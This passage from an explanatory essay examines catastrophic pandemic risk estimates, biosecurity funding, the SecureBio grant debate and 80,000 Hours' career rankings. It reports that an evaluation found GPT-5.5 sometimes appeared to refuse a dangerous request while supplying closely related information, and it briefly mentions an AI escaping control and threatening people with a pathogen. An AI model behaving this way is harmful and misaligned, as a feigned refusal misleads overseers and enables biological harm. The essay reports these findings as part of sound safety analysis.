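The effect of such defences on the risk of extinction is very uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. In 2017, he and Millett assumed that spending $250 billion on better health care would reduce the risk by 1%. These figures could both be right, since a filter may still stop a pathogen designed to defeat medicine. But nobody has tested either, and a fiftyfold difference in the assumed reduction changes the cost per life saved as much as a fiftyfold difference in the probability of extinction.

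Even among general measures, a funder's choice depends partly on the risk estimates. Someone preparing for another influenza pandemic would probably put vaccines and surveillance first. Coefficient Giving puts respirators and clean air first and says it is much less likely to fund detection, diagnostics or medical countermeasures. It wants protection that would still work if mirror bacteria spread through the environment, in which case people might have to filter their air for a long time. That ordering makes sense for a funder who gives considerable weight to the most extreme scenarios, but much less sense for one who accepts the superforecasters' view of them.

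### Whether better defences weaken safeguards

In a 2026 forum discussion, the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio raised the worry that AI companies may feel free to release more dangerous models or spend less on safeguards if they believe the world can detect and contain an outbreak. Other safety measures sometimes encourage risk-taking in this way, as when drivers with better brakes go faster.

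A small change in behaviour could cancel a small improvement in defences. In the example above, a general programme cuts expected deaths from all large epidemics by 1%. Companies would cancel this gain if they relaxed their safeguards enough to raise the risk AI adds by about 5%, or by about 22% if AI initially adds only 2,000 deaths a year.

The member of SecureBio's detection team who raised the worry thought the effect was probably real but small. Companies have much stronger reasons to keep safeguards, including their own moral concerns and fear of lawsuits, government orders and damage to their reputations. The grant would help detect an attack sooner, but it would not prevent most of the harm, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological catastrophe. Anyone who thought the indirect effect outweighed the direct one should also support work that visibly makes the world more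 dangerous in order to frighten others into action, a conclusion few people would accept.

The reply is convincing for a grant of this size. A company bears only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so a slight fall in expected deaths barely changes its incentives. The reply is less convincing for much stronger defences, especially if companies adopt risk thresholds. If a developer capped how much its models could add to the probability of an epidemic, it could release a more capable model whenever better defences made an outbreak less likely to spread, whereas a capability threshold would stay the same.

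SecureBio's author was more concerned that OpenAI might use the grant as proof that it takes the risk seriously, and so avoid pressure to do something more demanding. SecureBio also has a conflict of interest, because another of its divisions tests OpenAI's models. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and the grant gives neither OpenAI nor its Foundation formal control over what SecureBio publishes. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, the testing division reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then supplied closely related information that served the same purpose. This is good evidence that the division was independent in that case, though the author acknowledged that evaluators could still become more lenient over time without being asked to. OpenAI also paid for that evaluation, as AI companies usually do, so the conflict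 would exist even without the grant.

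## How 80,000 Hours turns the estimates into career advice

People choosing a career face much the same problem as funders, except that they are allocating years of work rather than money. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a typical career, advises people who want to use their careers to do as much good as they can. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to compare ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving. The foundation therefore pays both for much of the work on catastrophic biological risk and for advice that encourages people to enter the field.

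### How it ranks problems

80,000 Hours co-founder Todd recommends looking for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most by working on them (*A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*). A problem that threatens twice as much harm as another may still be a worse choice if ten times as many people already work on it. The organisation's *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* applies this reasoning to climate change, which it considers unlikely to end civilisation and which receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics.

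In 2016, 80,000 Hours published numerical scores that rated AI risk as over a thousand times as promising as health in developing countries, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*. The current list only ranks the problems, so readers can't tell whether the third is slightly or vastly less important than the first. Small Wars Journal (2026), a publication about irregular warfare, reprinted the list in January with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third.

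The second item is fairly new. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced an article on how small groups could use AI to seize power, and placed the problem near the top of the list. That put another AI problem above pandemics without any new estimate of biological risk. 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI "a significant bet" and accepts that AI progress may stall or other problems may turn out to matter more.

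### From the tournament to a recommendation

The profile of catastrophic pandemics takes its main figures from the 2022 tournament and calls them perhaps the best estimates available. In one place it gives the chance of human extinction as 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. The lower end appears to be the superforecasters' estimate for natural pathogens. The profile's summary instead starts the range at 1 in 10,000, the superforecasters' median for engineered pathogens.

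80,000 Hours gives three caveats about these estimates. First, there is little evidence that anyone can forecast accurately over decades. Second, the estimates varied widely. In both groups, individual estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 ranged from 1% or less to 25% or more. Third, the experts already worked on catastrophic risks, and other specialists might give lower figures.

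The estimates in a footnote differ even more widely. Toby Ord's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 is 3%, while one from a critical review of his book is 0.0002%, a 15,000-fold difference. A reader who sees only the summary's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would greatly underestimate the disagreement.

80,000 Hours nevertheless concludes that many more people should work on the problem. It gives three reasons: a catastrophic pandemic would be extremely bad, there seem to be few limits on how destructive an engineered one could be, and the measures against it have broad benefits. The second reason is the most contested. Thorstad and eurydicelives both doubt that anyone could make a pathogen capable of killing everyone, and the profile links to their essays but doesn't answer them in detail.

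The third reason can justify some of the work without any forecast about extinction. According to the profile, stockpiling enough reusable respirators for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year. COVID-19 cost the world economy well over $10 trillion. If the respirators prevented a tenth of the damage from a similar pandemic, they would save $1 trillion, so they would be worth buying if the annual chance of such a pandemic were above 0.25%. Marani and colleagues' historical estimate of that chance is 1.7%.

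### Why AI ranks higher

In *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, its 2026 guide to careers in the field, 80,000 Hours guesses that pandemics are somewhat less pressing than AI, but "probably not massively less pressing". It thinks AI is more likely to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and also seems more likely to shape the long-term future in other ways.

The argument about extinction depends on what happens to survivors. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a 2020 profile by the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis, points out that a disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 78 million people, far more than lived in prehistory and with much more knowledge. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should give most biological catastrophes less weight if humanity would reliably recover. The gap between the two fields narrows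 if a collapse might be permanent, or might leave a society that handles later dangers badly.

The tournament's forecasts support part of this ranking. Williams reports that both superforecasters and experts considered biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. But 80,000 Hours ranks pandemics above nuclear war, so it can't have based its ranking on those probabilities alone.

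Biosecurity is more solvable than AI safety because it can use established sciences such as virology and experts agree on several useful projects, while AI safety researchers still disagree about basic approaches. AI safety is more neglected, because biosecurity already has far more money and staff. The size of the funding gap depends on what one counts as biosecurity spending. Lewis put planned US biosecurity spending in 2019 at about $3 billion, whereas the current profile gives $17 billion for biodefence in the same year and $27 billion for 2026.

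The career guide also calls biosecurity less speculative than AI risk, because pandemics have killed tens of millions of people and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on that scale. This is a good argument for preparing for another influenza pandemic, but a much weaker one for prioritizing engineered pandemics that could cause human extinction, which are the reason pandemics rank so highly. No pathogen has come close to causing human extinction, and nobody has released an engineered one that caused a pandemic.

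### AI-enabled attacks fall between the categories

The 80,000 Hours website archive has separate headings for engineered pandemics, catastrophic AI misuse and power-seeking AI systems. A chatbot that helps a lone attacker make a virus belongs under both engineered pandemics and AI misuse. The pandemics profile also raises the possibility of an AI system escaping control and threatening people with a pathogen, which belongs under both engineered pandemics and power-seeking AI.

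Whether AI-enabled pandemics count as AI risk, pandemic risk or both can change how the two compare, even though the actual risks stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk from pandemics is 1%, the risk from AI is 3%, and both totals include the same 0.4% from AI-enabled pandemics. The risk from AI is then three times as large. If the 0.4% counts only as AI risk, the pandemic total falls to 0.6% and the risk from AI is five times as large. If it counts only as pandemic risk, the AI total falls to 2.6%, which is 2.6 times the pandemic total.

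The specific job matters more to a job-seeker than the category it falls under. The profile suggests research on safeguards for AI models used in biology and on better screening of DNA orders, and the career guide lists several fellowships on AI and biosecurity. The profile also says that one career could reduce both AI and biological risks. Lewis was more doubtful in 2020. He argued that someone who takes a biosecurity job partly to help with AI governance would usually do more by working on AI governance directly. His objection doesn't apply to people who build the safeguards, because the whole purpose of their work is to stop AI-enabled attacks.

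A copy of the profile from late November 2026 still relies on the tournament and cites neither the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues nor the later one by Parry and colleagues. The omission matters little for the ranking, because both surveys asked about far smaller outbreaks, and the risk of those could rise without an equal rise in the risk of extinction.

The profile says that AI models outperform most expert virologists on a test, and a footnote adds that today's models are probably much more capable. It doesn't mention the laboratory trial in which models from 2025 gave novices no significant benefit. A biologist deciding whether to specialise in preventing AI-enabled attacks should know both results.

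### Changes since 2020

When Lewis wrote his profile, the only relevant survey he knew of was the informal one from Oxford in 2008, and he advised giving it little weight. He also cited Millett and Snyder-Beattie's much lower figures. His own guess was that the chance of a human-caused event threatening civilisation this century was "around the 1% mark or greater". He took such an event to mean one that killed roughly a tenth of humanity.

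That guess lies between the medians that the tournament's two groups later gave for an engineered pathogen that bad. The current profile's figures are about the same size as Lewis's but come from a better source. Lewis thought biological risk should be a "junior" partner to AI, though not massively so, and the current profile compares the two in much the same way.

The recommended jobs have changed much more. The 2026 version of the career guide replaced *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy*, which 80,000 Hours first published in 2021 and updated in 2023.

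| | Main routes | Signs of a good fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's profile, 2020 | Government, above all in the United States, and science. Few jobs dealt directly with the worst risks | Discretion, advanced qualifications, US citizenship |
| Career guide, 2023 | Policy and technical research | A chance of a PhD place at a top-30 university, deep knowledge of one area and broad knowledge of others |
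| Career guide, 2026 | Founding and running organisations, engineering, policy, science, communication | Practical skill in any of these. A PhD is one useful sign among scientists |

In 2020 Lewis listed operations, engineering and entrepreneurship under "speculative possibilities". The 2026 guide, which he wrote with Aaron Gertler, puts "practical builders" first. They include people who can run a factory, sell ultraviolet lighting to a transit agency or install virus detection in airports. The guide's example of a background that gives someone an advantage in the field has also changed, from medicine to biology, physical engineering or entrepreneurship.

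80,000 Hours thinks biosecurity has a greater shortage of managers than AI safety does. Researchers have already found several promising measures, and the remaining work is to manufacture them and get them into use. Health care is also slow and heavily regulated, so a manager can help a lot by cutting several weeks from a six-month delay. Policy staff are needed to get measures into use too, since cheap respirators do little good if no government pays to store them.

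This shift makes the advice less dependent on forecasts. Lewis wanted people who would direct money and attention towards the worst risks, which requires judging how likely those risks are. But an engineer who makes a cheaper respirator helps against pandemics of every size.

### A biologist and a software engineer

80,000 Hours tells readers to consider personal fit as well as a problem's rank when choosing what to work on. Personal fit means how well they would do in a field compared with other people who might work in it. Readers can combine the two by multiplying the value of an average extra worker in each field by how much they would achieve relative to that worker.

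In an example with invented numbers, a biologist would achieve five times as much as the average worker in biosecurity but only as much as the average worker in AI safety. A software engineer would achieve as much as the average worker in biosecurity and twice as much as the average worker in AI safety. The example sets the value of average work in biosecurity at 1.

| | Biosecurity | AI safety, if average work there is worth 3 times as much | AI safety, if it is worth 100 times as much |
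|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| Software engineer | 1 | 6 | 200 |

If the fields differ threefold in favour of AI safety, the biologist should stay in biosecurity and the engineer should choose AI safety. If they differ a hundredfold, both should choose AI safety, because the biologist's training outweighs only a difference of less than fivefold. At the threefold difference, the engineer could choose biosecurity instead if she had also built up a manufacturing business and would achieve eight times as much as the average worker in that field.

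If an extra worker removed ten times as large a share of the risk in biosecurity as in AI safety, a hundredfold difference in estimated risk would become a tenfold difference in the value of the work, and the biologist should still move to AI safety. Personal fit could outweigh even the full hundredfold difference for someone who could do almost nothing useful in AI safety, but few people who are able to retrain are in that position.

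The choice between working on biorisk and working on AI risk depends on the ratio of the two risks. Someone who replaces the biorisk experts' 1% estimate with the superforecasters' 0.01% should therefore also check the superforecasters' estimate for AI. If both estimates fell a hundredfold, the biologist's choice between these fields wouldn't change, although work on global health might then be better than either.

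The time needed to retrain also affects the comparison. 80,000 Hours gives more weight to AI partly because artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive by 2030. If it did, a biologist who began four years of retraining in late 2026 would have little or no time to contribute beforehand, even though four years is only a tenth of a forty-year career. The possibility of such an early arrival makes AI look more urgent, but it is also a reason for people to use the skills they already have.

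Judging fit also means considering who would otherwise do the job. Lewis argued that another competent scientist could replace a vaccine researcher who cared about extinction, but that an official with the same concern who sets science budgets would be harder to replace. A similar question arises for people who could donate instead. *Detecting Pandemics Before It's Too Late* (2026) describes Jeff Kaufman, who with his wife gave away half their income from 2009 to 2022, over $2 million in total, or about $150,000 a year. After a conversation with someone from 80,000 Hours, he moved into pandemic prevention, and he now leads SecureBio's detection work. The move did more good than continuing to donate if he contributes enough beyond what the next-best candidate would have to make up for any donations he gave up.

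### If the extreme estimates are wrong

Critics of the estimates have good reason to suspect self-selection. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The advice comes from the same small community. Lewis thanked several people for their help with the 2020 profile, including Snyder-Beattie, who now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, and Bridget Williams, who later analysed the tournament's biological results. The people he thanked also included doubters such as David Manheim, who has questioned how many people would ever attempt an attack.

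The problem would still be serious without the experts' figures. The superforecasters' medians alone imply at least 9 million expected deaths from engineered pathogens by 2100, or about 115,000 a year, not counting future generations.

Lower estimates would weaken the case for concentrating on the worst pathogens. The profile says the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting outbreaks, with very little of it aimed at the most catastrophic ones, which it treats as a sign of neglect. If such outbreaks are as unlikely as Thorstad thinks, spending little on them may be reasonable, and an extra person might do more good in ordinary public health.

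People can take some of the routes that 80,000 Hours recommends without first deciding whether they accept the extreme estimates. George Mason University teaches biodefence at master's and doctoral level, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs fellowships that place scientists in policy work. Neither organisation is part of the effective altruism movement. A biologist could take one of these routes and later work on hospital preparedness, laboratory safety or engineered pandemics, depending on which she came to think mattered most.
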